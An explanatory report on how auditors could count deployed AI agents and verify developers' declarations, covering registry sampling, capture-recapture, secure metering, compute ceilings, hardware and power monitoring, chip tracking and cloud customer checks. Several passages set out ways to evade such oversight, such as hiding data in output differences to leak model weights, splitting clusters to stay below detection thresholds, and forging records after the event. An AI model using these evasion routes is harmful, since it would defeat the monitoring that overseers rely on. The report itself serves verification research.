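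A sample would have been enough for ERC-8004. If Xiong and colleagues had checked 400 random entries instead of the whole registry, their estimate of the share with a valid file listing a service would probably have been between 4.5% and 9.5%, close to the actual 7%. With so few entries, they could also have contacted each listed service.

The auditor has to sample entries rather than customers. On the invented platform, the retail chain owns two-thirds of the entries, but an auditor who picked ten of the 40 customers at random and tested all their agents would have a 75% chance of missing the chain. It may be even better to sample the chain and the small businesses separately, then weight the results by the number of entries in each group. The auditor could then tell whether the false entries were concentrated in one group.

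Sampling is much less useful for finding a few important false entries. If one entry out of 12,000 is false, the auditor has to test 11,400 to have a 95% chance of finding it. Missing that entry wouldn't matter when checking a total, but it could matter a great deal when investigating one agent.

### Estimating how many agents are missing

Sampling entries from a developer's list can't reveal agents missing from it, however large the sample. To find omissions, the auditor needs a second list from a source the developer doesn't control, such as records of agents that have visited a large group of websites.

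Ecologists use a similar method, called capture-recapture, to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some, mark them, put them back, and later see what proportion of a second catch has marks. *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) mentions that researchers have also used the method to estimate the number of faults in a large computer program and the number of academic articles on a topic.

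Suppose a registry lists 8,000 agents, and websites independently identify 1,500, of which 1,200 are on the registry. Registered agents make up 80% of those that the websites saw. If the same is true of agents in general, the 8,000 are 80% of the total, which must therefore be 10,000:

N = (8,000 × 1,500) / 1,200 = 10,000

This calculation, the Lincoln-Petersen estimator, suggests that 2,000 agents are missing from the registry, although the websites saw only 300 of them.

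The auditor should remove false entries from the registry before making this estimate. If 1,200 of the 8,000 entries were invented, all 1,200 matches would come from the 6,800 genuine entries, because websites would never have seen the invented agents. Removing the false entries would lower the estimate to 8,500. If they were left in, a reporter who padded the registry would make the auditor think that more agents were missing than really were.

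*Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* (2026), which applies a more advanced version of the method to deaths in the Gaza conflict, lists four assumptions behind the simple estimator. All four are hard to satisfy with agents:

- *The population doesn't change between the two lists.* Some agents exist only for minutes, so a registry copied on 30 September and website records from the whole of that month describe different populations.
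- *Every agent is equally likely to appear on a given list.* An agent that books flights visits many websites, while one that tidies up a company's files may never visit any.
- *Appearing on one list doesn't affect the chance of appearing on the other.* An owner who registers an agent is probably also more willing to let it identify itself to websites.
- *The auditor can match agents between lists without mistakes.* If 10% of the true matches go unnoticed, 1,200 becomes 1,080 and the estimate rises to about 11,100.

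Dependence between the lists may be the worst of these problems, because the auditor can't detect it from the two lists alone. The websites recorded 15% of the registered agents (1,200 of 8,000). To get 10,000, the auditor must assume the websites also recorded 15% of the unregistered ones. A different assumption would give a very different total from the same data.

| Share of unregistered agents that websites saw | Unregistered agents | Total |
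|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| 15% | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| 5% | 6,000 | 14,000 |
| 1% | 30,000 | 38,000 |

By comparison, chance alone would move the estimate of 10,000 by only about 230 in either direction.

The simple estimate is more likely to be too low than too high. *On the estimation of population size* (2017) reports that in public health and demography, people on one list are often more likely to be on the other, which leads researchers to underestimate the population. Owners who want to hide their agents will presumably try to keep them off both lists. But if the second list came from complaints about badly behaved agents, it might include an unusually large share of unregistered ones, and the estimate would be too high.

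A third or fourth list can help. *Population Size Estimation with Many Lists and Heterogeneity* (2024) describes two common approaches. Researchers can group similar members of the population and assume that the lists are independent within each group. They can also model how several lists depend on one another, if they assume that no interaction involves all the lists at once. An auditor might estimate the numbers of shopping, coding and customer-service agents separately, since agents of one type should be about equally visible to websites. No statistical method can estimate the number of agents that had no chance of appearing on any list.

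The example most firmly supports a minimum of 8,300 agents, made up of the 8,000 registered agents and 300 unregistered ones observed on the websites. This minimum holds if the registered agents are genuine and the matching is accurate. It doesn't depend on independence, and it may be enough for a regulator who wants to show that a registry is incomplete.

Matching agents would be difficult today because almost none of the products in Staufer and colleagues' index sign their requests to websites. An outsider also has no obvious second list of agents that work only inside a company. The company may have several internal records, such as access logs and monitoring data, but someone who wanted to hide an agent could leave it out of all of them.

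### Can agents or their users supply the evidence?

Advertisers in the 1990s paid websites according to how many people saw an advertisement, which gave the sites an incentive to overstate their visitor numbers. *Secure Accounting and Auditing on the Web* calls this incentive "enormous". Surveys of internet users could give reasonable figures for the most popular sites but not for small ones. Cryptographers therefore looked for ways to make a site prove its visits with evidence that only visitors could supply, an approach called secure metering.

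Matthew Franklin and Dahlia Malkhi published the first rigorous approach to metering website visits in 1997. Their 2000 patent, *Method and apparatus for secure and auditable metering over a communications network*, describes attaching a small program to each web page that runs on the visitor's computer and uses a timing function to measure how long the visit lasts. The function takes computing time, so a site inventing visits would have to do that computation itself. Naor and Pinkas considered this too weak where a lot of money was at stake, since sites could still inflate their counts and visitors could refuse to cooperate.

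Their own scheme splits a secret among the visitors so that the site can recover it only after enough of them visit. Suppose an auditor wants proof that at least two people visited. The auditor chooses a secret line, such as y = 5 + 3x, and gives each potential visitor one point on it. The first gets x = 1, y = 8, and the second gets x = 2, y = 11. Visitors give their points to the site when they visit. The site needs two points to work out where the line crosses the vertical axis. Once it has them, it sends the auditor the answer, 5, as proof.

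To require k visits, the auditor replaces the line with a curve that takes k points to determine (a polynomial of degree k − 1). A second variable gives every site a different secret for each day, so visitors don't have to contact the auditor again. Naor and Pinkas do the arithmetic with whole numbers up to about 2 billion, so a site that is one visit short has about a one in 2 billion chance of guessing the proof.

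The scheme could work reasonably well for counting a platform's customers. An auditor could give a secret to each of the hypothetical platform's 40 businesses, and the platform could then prove that at least 35 of them had used it in September without revealing which. It couldn't prove more than 40, however many fake agents it created. The method depends on an earlier identity check, in which the auditor makes sure that the 40 businesses are real and separate.

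Secure metering works much less well if the reporter controls the "visitors". Naor and Pinkas show that each visitor who gives its secret to the site reduces the number of real visits the site needs by one. If a thousand visitors do this, the site can prove a thousand visits that never happened. A company that runs its own agents holds all of their secrets, so it could produce the proof without starting a single agent. Secure metering would therefore provide almost no evidence that Anthropic runs roughly 30,000 internal agents.

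Naor and Pinkas anticipated that someone might organise a large group of people and sell their visits to websites. They proposed measuring how many of a site's visitors are new each day, since a hired group would keep returning. This test doesn't work well for agents, because a platform with loyal customers should see the same agents every day.

Secure metering has other limits. It proves only that a number is at least k, so it cannot detect understatement, and a site with almost k visits has no proof unless the auditor helps it. Visitors can also sabotage the count. Ogata and Kurosawa (2000) showed in *Provably Secure Metering Scheme* that just two malicious visitors could stop a site from producing a correct proof under the schemes of Naor and Pinkas, and they designed replacements that they proved secure. Under the older schemes, a competitor who registered two agents on a platform could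 have stopped the platform from proving an honest total.

### How arms inspectors count missiles

Arms-control inspectors have long checked totals reported by a party that may want to deceive them. Under New START, a treaty that limited American and Russian nuclear weapons from 2011 to 2026, each side gave every missile and heavy bomber a unique identifier and regularly told the other how many it had and where. Each side could make up to 18 inspections a year at short notice. Inspectors at a missile base could compare what they found with the declared data. They didn't have to visit every base, because the host couldn't be sure which one they would choose next.

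New START required both countries to reveal where their weapons were. A country that fears an attack may refuse, and Philippe and colleagues designed their cryptographic escrow for such a case, using North Korea as the example. North Korea would commit to a complete list of its nuclear sites when negotiations began but reveal the sites one at a time as talks progressed. The commitment would be a string of 256 or 512 bits, which its diplomats could bring on a piece of paper.

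The escrow is a Merkle tree with an entry for every location in North Korea. Philippe and colleagues define the locations with a grid of 151,200 points, roughly a mile apart. Each entry commits North Korea either to a description of a site or to the statement that nothing is there. The entries have layers, so North Korea could first reveal that a location is a storage site and only later, before an inspection, reveal how many warheads it holds. Each entry also includes a random number from an outside party, to prove that North Korea didn't prepare the entry before receiving the number.

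Glaser and Philippe (2017), in *Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification*, distinguish a declaration's correctness from its completeness. To check correctness, inspectors would visit revealed sites, compare the contents with the entry, and attach tags with unique identifiers so that nobody could present the same item again elsewhere.

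Inspectors would rely on challenges to check that the declaration is complete. If the United States suspected a location, North Korea would have to open the entry for that location alone. If the entry showed a declared site, inspectors could visit it later. If not, a special inspection would be needed to show that nothing forbidden was happening there. Philippe and colleagues expect this risk of exposure to encourage North Korea to declare everything at the start.

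Random inspections wouldn't be a practical substitute for challenges. If North Korea had hidden ten sites, inspectors choosing locations at random would need to visit about 39,000 for a 95% chance of finding one. Inspectors need satellite images or other intelligence to decide where to look.

An auditor could also use challenges for agents. If a website reported an unfamiliar agent, the auditor could ask the developer to prove whether that agent was on its committed list. If the list is sorted, the developer can prove that an agent is absent by showing the two adjacent entries it would fall between. The 300 unregistered agents in the earlier example would be obvious candidates for a challenge.

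Most of what makes missiles countable doesn't apply to software, though:

- *Copying.* Building a missile takes a factory and a lot of time, while copying an agent can take seconds. A correct count of agents in the morning may be badly wrong by noon.
- *Identifiers.* A tag stays on one missile. An agent's identifier is data, and a copy of the agent can carry the same identifier and the same secret key.
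- *Location.* A missile has to be somewhere on the map, so an inspector can ask about every location. Nobody has a complete map of the places where an agent could run, and an agent can move to another country without anyone seeing it leave.
- *Absence.* UNIDIR describes how a country could demonstrate that it was keeping to a limit by opening randomly chosen silos to satellites and showing that they were empty. An idle server doesn't prove much, because the agents it ran an hour ago could now be running elsewhere.
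- *Evidence after the event.* Inspectors who arrive late may still find a missile or signs that it was there. A deleted agent may leave nothing except logs, and the reporter usually keeps those.

Inspectors can tag a computer chip, find it again and count it, much as they can a missile, and every running agent needs a chip. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) argues that computing hardware is easier to control verifiably than data or algorithms because it is a physical asset.

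## What can computing hardware reveal about the number of agents running?

A chip can do only a limited amount of computing each second. An auditor who knows how many chips a developer has can therefore estimate how many agents could be active at once, and reject any reported total far above that.

Language models write in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and a chip has to do a calculation with the model's weights for each one. The ceiling is therefore

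maximum agents active at once = total tokens per second / tokens per second per active agent

Suppose a developer has 10,000 chips that each produce 2,000 tokens a second, and an active agent uses 50 tokens a second. Together the chips produce 20 million tokens a second, enough for 400,000 active agents. If each agent is active only a tenth of the time, the same chips could serve 4 million deployed agents, as long as no more than 400,000 are active at once.

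*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) assumes the rate of 2,000 tokens a second for each NVIDIA Hopper chip. It also cites a reported rate of about 14,800 tokens a second for an eight-chip machine running DeepSeek's older V3 and R1 models. That is about 1,850 per chip, which lowers the ceiling to 370,000. The reported rate covers only the machines that generate output, but agents also use computing to read a lot of text. An auditor in 2026 would do better to time the developer's current model on a few of the developer's chips.

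The table starts with these two rates. Each later row changes DeepSeek's rate or the speed of the agents, using illustrative numbers.

| Assumption | Tokens per second per chip | Tokens per second per agent | Active at once on 10,000 chips | Deployed, if active a tenth of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed rate | 2,000 | 50 | 400,000 | 4 million |
| DeepSeek's reported rate | 1,850 | 50 | 370,000 | 3.7 million |
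| Half the chips are busy reading | 925 on average | 50 | 185,000 | 1.85 million |
| Larger model, with ten times the computing per token | 185 | 50 | 37,000 | 370,000 |
| Small batches, for faster replies | 800 | 100 | 80,000 | 800,000 |
| Slower agents | 1,850 | 10 | 1.85 million | 18.5 million |

A chip can process requests from many agents in one batch, fetching the model's weights from memory once for all of them. Larger batches raise total output, but each agent waits longer for its next token. Idle time affects the number of deployed agents even more than batching does. An agent produces nothing while it waits for a program to finish or a person to reply. If agents were active 1% of the time instead of 10%, DeepSeek's rate would allow 37 million of them.

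With so much uncertainty, an auditor can use the ceiling to refute only very exaggerated claims. A start-up with 100 chips couldn't run a million agents at once, since DeepSeek's rate would allow 3,700 and a rate ten times higher would allow only 37,000. But the start-up might pay another company to run the model, in which case its own chips wouldn't limit the number of agents and the auditor would need to see the bills.

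For a large developer, the limit that computing hardware puts on the number of agents is usually too high to be useful. Anthropic's reported 30,000 internal agents would need only about 810 chips if each agent ran at 50 tokens a second. A million agents would need about 27,000 chips at the same rate, and the largest AI projects were approaching hundreds of thousands of chips in early 2025.

### What would an auditor have to verify?

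The ceiling also can't detect agents that a developer left out. For that, the auditor has to know what the chips were doing. The fullest account of how to find out comes from research on treaties between rival countries. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, use existing research and 18 expert interviews to set out what inspectors would need to establish. Three of their goals bear on counting agents: the declared work really happened as described, the declared clusters (groups of connected chips) did nothing else, and no undeclared clusters exist. (Another goal, checking that the declared work obeys the rules, doesn't affect the count.)

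| Goal | Technical mechanisms | Readiness in 2025, according to Baker and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Declared work is accurate | Chips sign records of what they ran; devices record traffic between chips; trusted chips re-run samples | A limited version of signed records exists, but current chips are probably hackable; re-running needs secure facilities and better tests for faked results |
| Declared clusters do nothing else | Complete signed records; traffic recorders; power sensors that help account for all computing | The strongest recorders need redesigned hardware beside the chips; interpreting sensor data is an unsolved problem |
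| No undeclared clusters exist | Tracking chips from factory to destruction; chips or servers that refuse unapproved work | Existing chips are hard to trace; making hardware tamper-proof is a major technical challenge |

Whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence agencies could contribute to all three goals. Baker and colleagues think these sources would be the quickest to put in place but can't say how reliable they would be. An employee who saw the company's usage figures might tell an inspector the true number of agents.

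Building verification into AI chips would give the most direct view of what the chips are doing. However, Baker and colleagues cite an Intel report of 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's technologies for this kind of security. Designers usually can't fix a hardware flaw after manufacture, and replacing 4 million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

These methods also target very large projects. Baker and colleagues define large-scale use as thousands of high-end chips working for several months, and accept that smaller uses could go undetected within the sensors' margin of error. This seriously limits the methods' value for counting agents, because all 30,000 of Anthropic's reported agents could fit on the 810 chips in the earlier estimate, which is below the threshold. In a cluster of 100,000 chips, a 5% error could leave 185,000 agents undetected.

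### Re-running a sample of the declared work

An auditor can check a declared session by running the same model on the same input and comparing the results. The results can differ slightly even when the declaration is accurate, because computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the total. If a computer keeps three digits and adds 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right, it gets 100, because it rounds down after each step. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which it rounds to 101. Chips add millions of numbers in an order that depends on the hardware, the software and the batch size.

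Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that an auditor can usually reproduce a model's output to the last bit by knowing and matching the type of chip, software versions, number format, batch size and division of work between chips. Two A100 chips from different hosting companies also gave identical results. The exceptions were some compressed models whose software adds numbers in whatever order they become available.

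The auditor may not need the same chips. Cankaya wrote a program that runs on an ordinary processor and predicts the exact output of several kinds of NVIDIA chip. Most tests covered separate parts of Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, and one covered a full pass through it. Speed may be a problem, since an expert told Baker and colleagues that emulating AI chips costs around 10,000 times as much as using them. An auditor could probably check only short samples this way.

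Most of the conditions stay fixed while a model runs, but the batch size, which is the number of requests a chip is handling together, keeps changing, so the developer has to record it at every step. This record could help with counting agents. For example, an auditor could add up the batch sizes on all chips at noon to get the number of sessions producing text at that moment.

Re-running can also test whether the recorded batch sizes are true. If a developer declared 20 requests but the chip handled 30, the rounding would often be different. But Cankaya found that neighbouring batch sizes, such as 4 and 5, sometimes gave identical results, and that batch size made no difference when models were reading more than about 4,000 tokens of input. The content of the other requests never affected the result, so a mismatch could suggest that a chip had handled extra requests but couldn't show what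 they were.

Even a perfect match covers only the session that the auditor re-ran. To rule out other work, the auditor has to account for all the time the chips were available, a method known as compute accounting. In September, 10,000 chips provide 7.2 million chip-hours. If the auditor verifies 95% of these, the remaining 360,000 are equivalent to 500 chips running all month. At DeepSeek's rate, those chips could support about 18,500 active agents.

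### Fingerprinting a cluster's traffic

A developer could still invent records after the event. To prevent this, Cankaya and colleagues propose recording everything that enters or leaves a cluster as it happens, using a device on every link between the cluster and the outside world. The device copies each message and computes a hash, and only the hash goes to the auditor. Both sides note the time the hash arrives, and the developer keeps the original messages. The hashes commit the developer to a record of its traffic, in the same way that it can commit to a list of agents.

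The auditor can later pick any hash and ask the developer to explain it. Suppose each hash covers 150 messages of one token each, and two prompts produce answers of 120 and 70 tokens. The first hash covers the whole first answer and the first 30 tokens of the second. The developer sends both prompts and answers to a secure facility, which re-runs the model, rebuilds the 150 messages and hashes them. If the new hash matches the old one, the declared work accounts for that traffic. The auditor needs to check only a random sample of hashes.

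The design doesn't require a processor that both sides trust. Passive optical splitters divide the light in a fibre so that each side can watch what the device sends without interfering with it. Both sides contribute to any random numbers the device needs. But Cankaya and colleagues assume that inspectors can rule out any other way of communicating with the cluster, including by radio or through power lines. They also leave the design of the secure facility to other researchers.

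Nobody had built the device when its designers published their design. Their software simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, while they estimate that a cluster of 100,000 chips could send out about 320,000. They note that similar equipment already processes 100,000 megabits a second on a single link, so speed may not be the main obstacle. Storage shouldn't be an obstacle either. In the worst case, the developer would need to keep 1,260 petabytes a year, on hard drives costing about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of the data centre.

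Hidden messages are a harder problem. If re-running tolerates small differences in a model's output, a developer can hide information in those differences. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 200,000 chips could leak 40 megabits a second this way, enough to send a one-terabyte model in under three days. Requiring the re-run output to match exactly would prevent most of this leakage.

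For counting agents, a bigger weakness is that the device monitors only traffic that crosses the cluster's boundary. Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge that it directly prevents only the removal of results, not the hidden work that produces them. A thousand research agents could write code and run experiments inside the cluster for a week, then send out a single page of conclusions. Recording traffic between the chips might reveal these agents, and the same researchers are working on devices to do that.

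### What does electricity use reveal?

A chip's power use can show whether it was working and sometimes what kind of work it was doing. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) doubted that power use alone could distinguish training a model from using one, because a developer could accept slightly slower training to disguise it. They suggested that inspectors first record the power use of approved work while checking the code, and later look for departures from that pattern.

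*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested this idea on one NVIDIA H200 chip. Kimpson clamped a sensor to the chip's power supply and recorded 23.4 hours of electric current while the chip was idle, running a small model or training it. A detector that had learned only from permitted work caught all 188 periods of training hidden in that work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. Earlier detectors had learned from examples of training, and Kimpson notes that one caught only 43% of training disguised in a way it hadn't seen.

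The new detector depends heavily on the original recording. If the recording leaves out some permitted work, the detector may raise constant alarms, so the auditor at least knows that something is wrong. If the developer secretly trains a model during the recording, the detector can later miss hidden training. Kimpson used a model with 168 million parameters, far smaller than those that leading developers use, and didn't test a developer who adjusts the disguise to fool the detector.

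Using a building's electricity meter would take less equipment than putting a sensor on every chip. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) models the metered power as a fixed overhead plus the power used by the AI workload. In this model, training causes a regular pulse at a particular frequency and ordinary use doesn't.

Both tests look for training, but an auditor can also use them to lower the estimate of the maximum number of agents. If half of the 10,000 chips were training models, only the other half could have been serving agents, which reduces the maximum from 370,000 to 185,000. Some training also involves running agents, and the auditor would have to decide whether to count those. Neither test shows whether a busy chip is serving one agent or forty.

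### Counting the chips and looking for hidden ones

These calculations all depend on knowing how many chips the developer has. Scher and Thiergart propose that owners register their AI chips and that inspectors visit data centres to count them, check their unique identifiers and install cameras. They consider each method in the table highly feasible with enough political support.

| Method | Time needed | Main weakness |
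|---|---|---|
| Register of chip owners and locations | Under 1 year | Owners may leave chips out |
| Counting chips and checking identifiers on site | Under 1 year | Covers only the sites inspectors visit |
| Continuous checks on what enters and leaves a site | Under 2 years | Says nothing about chips that were never there |
| Locating chips by how quickly they answer signals | 2 to 4 years | Someone could extract a chip's secret key and fake its location |
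| Satellite images | Under 1 year | Unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from others |

New chips are easier to track than old ones. Scher and Thiergart report that fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced chips, so inspectors could track those chips from the factory. But millions of AI chips were already in use by 2024, and Scher and Thiergart knew of no central record of their locations.

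Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for secret data centres, because the world has tens of thousands of data centres and developers are getting better at spreading one project over several small sites. They think a search might find a site with more than 50,000 AI chips but would be unreliable for smaller ones. Baker and colleagues add that a country could build data centres underground or underwater, but would need builders and suppliers who might reveal the project.

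Agents are even easier to spread out than training, because chips that run separate agents don't need fast connections to each other. One of the proposals Scher and Thiergart find most promising would divide chips into groups of about 128, with outside links too slow for large training runs but fast enough for text. At DeepSeek's rate, each group could still run about 4,700 agents, so inspectors who were satisfied that there was no large training run could miss thousands of agents at every small site.

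Agents can also run on chips that aren't on a register. Harack and colleagues note that the most powerful gaming chips are nearly as capable as specialised AI chips. A register could include them, but inspectors would then have to keep track of many people's home computers. For a developer whose model isn't public, Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping the weights inside a closely monitored data centre. If that succeeded, an auditor would need to look in only one place for agents using the model. This wouldn't help with open models, which anyone can download.

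### How soon could any of this work?

Researchers disagree about how soon inspectors could reliably check what a data centre is doing. Harack and colleagues are the most optimistic. They think developers couldn't convincingly show what a data centre was doing in 2025, but could within a few years of serious effort. Monitoring devices separate from the AI chips might take as little as several months to design, build and install. The parties to a treaty would also jointly build and guard a neutral data centre, where they could re-run work without revealing it to each other.

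Scher and Thiergart call such shared infrastructure "a tall order". The code and model weights involved might be among a government's most sensitive secrets, comparable to the locations of its nuclear weapons. Scher and Thiergart estimate that developing a secure processor and tamper-proof box for existing AI chips would take one to two years, and mass production another year. This device is more ambitious than some that Harack and colleagues consider, which probably explains part of the difference.

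Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every technical problem they identified, but they expect developers to be able to get around most of the technical methods until researchers have built and attacked them. Their caution seems justified, since the traffic device was still a design in 2026 and the power test covered only one chip. The estimate of several months could still be right, because it assumes a concentrated effort that nobody seems to have made.

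They also disagree about whistleblower programmes and interviews. Scher and Thiergart think these are likely to be effective, while Harack and colleagues think they are too unreliable for a treaty to depend on. Baker and colleagues point out that leading models have needed hundreds of contributors, any of whom might reveal a violation, but that running a model on a small scale takes few people. A company could probably hide a few thousand agents from most of its staff more easily than the training of a new model.

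### How many agents does a busy chip represent?

Suppose a developer with 10,000 chips declares 100,000 agents active at once and no other work. At DeepSeek's rate and 50 tokens a second per agent, those agents would need about 2,700 chips. If sensors show all 10,000 chips running models at full capacity, the declaration doesn't account for about 7,300 of them. Those chips could run 270,000 more agents, but they might instead be running an ordinary chat service. The declared agents might also be using a larger model than the auditor assumed. The auditor would therefore have good reason to ask for the session logs, but not to accuse the developer of hiding 270,000 agents.

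The same problem arises when the hardware records are complete. On the invented platform, 180 agents and their 420 sub-agents were working at noon. If all of them were producing text at that moment, the batch sizes would add up to 600. The auditor could not tell from the chips' work which sessions were sub-agents, and would need identifiers in the logs to get from 600 to 180. If half the sessions were waiting for a web page to load, the batch sizes would add up to only 300.

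The chips also wouldn't show whether the sessions belonged to 40 businesses or one, which would have to come from customer records. The chips would provide no evidence about the platform's headline total of 12,000 registered agents, because 11,820 of those weren't working at noon.

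## How can accounts at cloud and model providers be matched to real customers?

Cloud and model providers can see who opened each account, who pays for it and which access keys it uses. An auditor can use these records, but not the chips themselves, to count the customers behind a set of accounts. The number of accounts is a poor guide to the number of customers, because one customer can legitimately hold hundreds of accounts and one account can serve hundreds of people.

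### From an organisation to an access key

A large provider usually arranges its customer records in levels. The last column describes an invented retail group with 300 shops.

| Level | What it is | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation | The customer's top-level record, from which it manages everything else | 1 |
| Billing account | The record of who pays and how | 4, one per country |
| Project | A container that keeps one piece of work separate, with its own data, permissions and costs | 300, one per shop |
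| User | A person or program that can sign in | 2,000 |
| Access key | A secret code that a program sends to show that it may use the service | 5,000 |

One billing account can pay for many projects, and one user can work in several of them. A key normally belongs to a single user or project, but anyone who has a copy can use it.

The group has good reasons to keep its shops in separate projects. A thief who steals the key to one project can't read the other shops' data. Managers can see what each shop spends, and a programming mistake in one shop can't use up the whole group's allowance. Companies also open separate projects to test software or to keep data in a particular country, and they inherit projects when they buy a company that already has its own.

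Providers name these levels differently. A Google Cloud project is roughly equivalent to an Amazon Web Services account, so the retail group could have 300 accounts at Amazon and four billing accounts at Google for the same work. An auditor adding up accounts across providers has to choose one level to count first.

### From 600 accounts to 158 owners

A hypothetical model provider has 600 accounts. The retail group holds 300, and 30 smaller companies hold four each. Another 100 are in the names of individuals, and a reseller, which buys access and sells it on, holds the remaining 80.

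| Step | What changes | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Count the accounts | | 600 |
| Group them by organisation | The retail group becomes 1, the companies 30 and the reseller 1, while the individuals stay at 100 | 132 |
| Replace the reseller with its customers | 1 becomes 50 | 181 |
| Merge customers who appear twice | 10 companies also bought through the reseller, and 6 individuals had a second account | 165 |
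| Merge customers with the same owner | One person owns 8 of the companies | 158 |

An auditor who stopped after the first grouping would have reported 132 customers, which is fairly close to 158 only because two large errors partly cancelled out. The reseller had hidden 49 customers, and 23 of the apparent customers were duplicates or shared an owner with another.

The last step depends on finding each company's beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls it. In 2024, the US Department of Commerce proposed defining a beneficial owner as an individual who exercises substantial control over a customer, or who owns or controls at least 25% of it, as quoted in the National Law Review. Under this definition, a company with four equal shareholders has at least four beneficial owners, but one with five may have only the person who runs it, because each shareholder has just 20%.

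The example avoids this problem by assuming each customer has one owner. In practice, an auditor who wants to know how many independent customers a provider has should count groups of customers under common control, because adding up beneficial owners would count the first company four times.

### How does a provider identify its customers?

In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), Egan and Heim proposed that the US government require companies that rent out AI computing to identify their customers, much as banks do. The checks would apply above a threshold of computing power. The government would adjust the threshold over time to cover developers of the most advanced models without burdening everyone else. Providers would keep records and report high-risk customers.

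The government was already working on identity checks for cloud customers, but to stop hackers. The law firm Mayer Brown (2024) explains that a 2021 executive order told the Department of Commerce to require providers to verify their foreign customers. The department published a detailed proposal in January 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). As Rapa and Evans explain in *U.S. Department of Commerce Publishes Proposed Rule*, it would have applied to American cloud providers and their foreign resellers. The proposal is a useful guide to what identification involves:

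1. *Collect identity.* The provider asks for a name, address, email address, phone number and source of payment. It also records the internet addresses from which the customer uses the account.
2. *Verify documents.* The provider might look up a company's registration number in the official register and check a director's passport. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, notes that the proposal left providers free to choose methods suited to the risk, but required a plan for customers who fail.
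3. *Find the beneficial owner.* The provider follows the chain of ownership until it reaches people. Someone who owns 60% of a holding company that owns half of the customer has an indirect share of 30% (0.6 × 0.5), which is above the 25% threshold.
4. *Monitor use.* A new payment card or a sudden change of country may mean that the account has a new owner. The proposal would also have made providers report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks.
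5. *Keep records.* The proposal set a period of two years, so an auditor could still match accounts some time after they closed.

The third step is the most important for an auditor counting customers, because the first two would confirm that all eight companies in the example exist but would not show that one person owns them.

### What does US law require?

The Department of Commerce doesn't appear to have finalised the 2024 proposal. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AI policy database AGORA, lists it as proposed but not enacted. The proposal also drew on a 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. In March 2026 he extended the national emergency that provides the legal basis for the identity checks, through the Federal Register's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled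 Activities* (2026). The extension doesn't itself require providers to identify anyone.

A separate bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would let the government restrict renting advanced chips through the cloud in the same way as exporting them. The House debated it on 12 January 2026 (Congressional Record, *Remote Access Security Act*, 2026) and, according to Mondaq, passed it by 369 votes to 22. Mint's *Nvidia flags legal risks for chip buyers* reports that the Senate still hadn't passed it in mid-November, and it will lapse unless it passes before this Congress ends in January 2027. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy supports the bill, but argues in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* that the Senate's version defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly.

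The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that controls exports, issued a rule without waiting for the bill. The rule, announced in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), is meant to stop companies from getting around chip restrictions by renting computing in other countries. It took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), with public comments open until January.

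Under the new rule, a seller needs a licence to supply advanced chips if it knows that a data centre abroad will provide more than a set amount of computing to companies that are based in China or certain other countries, or have a parent company there. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) estimates that 758 NVIDIA H100 chips would exceed the limit. To show that it didn't know, the seller has to get information about how the data centre checks its customers and who owns them. If the data centre won't or can't provide enough information, the government presumes that the seller knew.

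The rule gives data centres abroad a strong reason to find out who owns their customers, since they may otherwise struggle to buy chips. The limit applies to all the restricted companies at a data centre together, so splitting one company's use over a hundred accounts doesn't get around it unless the accounts hide who owns them. But the rule doesn't cover data centres in the United States, and it won't produce a count of customers. Only the bureau has a right to see the records, so auditors can't demand them. Even 757 chips, just under the limit, could run about 28,000 active agents at the rate reported for DeepSeek's older models.

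An earlier rule, published in the Federal Register in January 2026, covers some chips sold to China itself. It requires the recipient to screen its customers to prevent unauthorised remote access.

The November rule may not survive in its present form. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the bureau used to advise that renting out computing wasn't subject to export controls, and had asked Congress for the Remote Access Security Act. A company challenging the rule could reasonably ask why the bureau wanted that law if it already had the authority to issue the rule.

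### The 24,000 accounts that Anthropic linked

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the accounts had over 16 million exchanges with Claude. Training one model on another's answers, known as distillation, is common and often legitimate. But Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and it says the accounts broke its terms of service.

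| Company | Exchanges | How Anthropic says it linked the accounts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Shared payment methods, identical patterns of use and coordinated timing; data attached to requests led to particular researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Data attached to requests matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Data attached to requests and signs of shared infrastructure; timing matched its public product plans |

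Anthropic also compared internet addresses, and in some cases other companies had seen the same activity on their own platforms.

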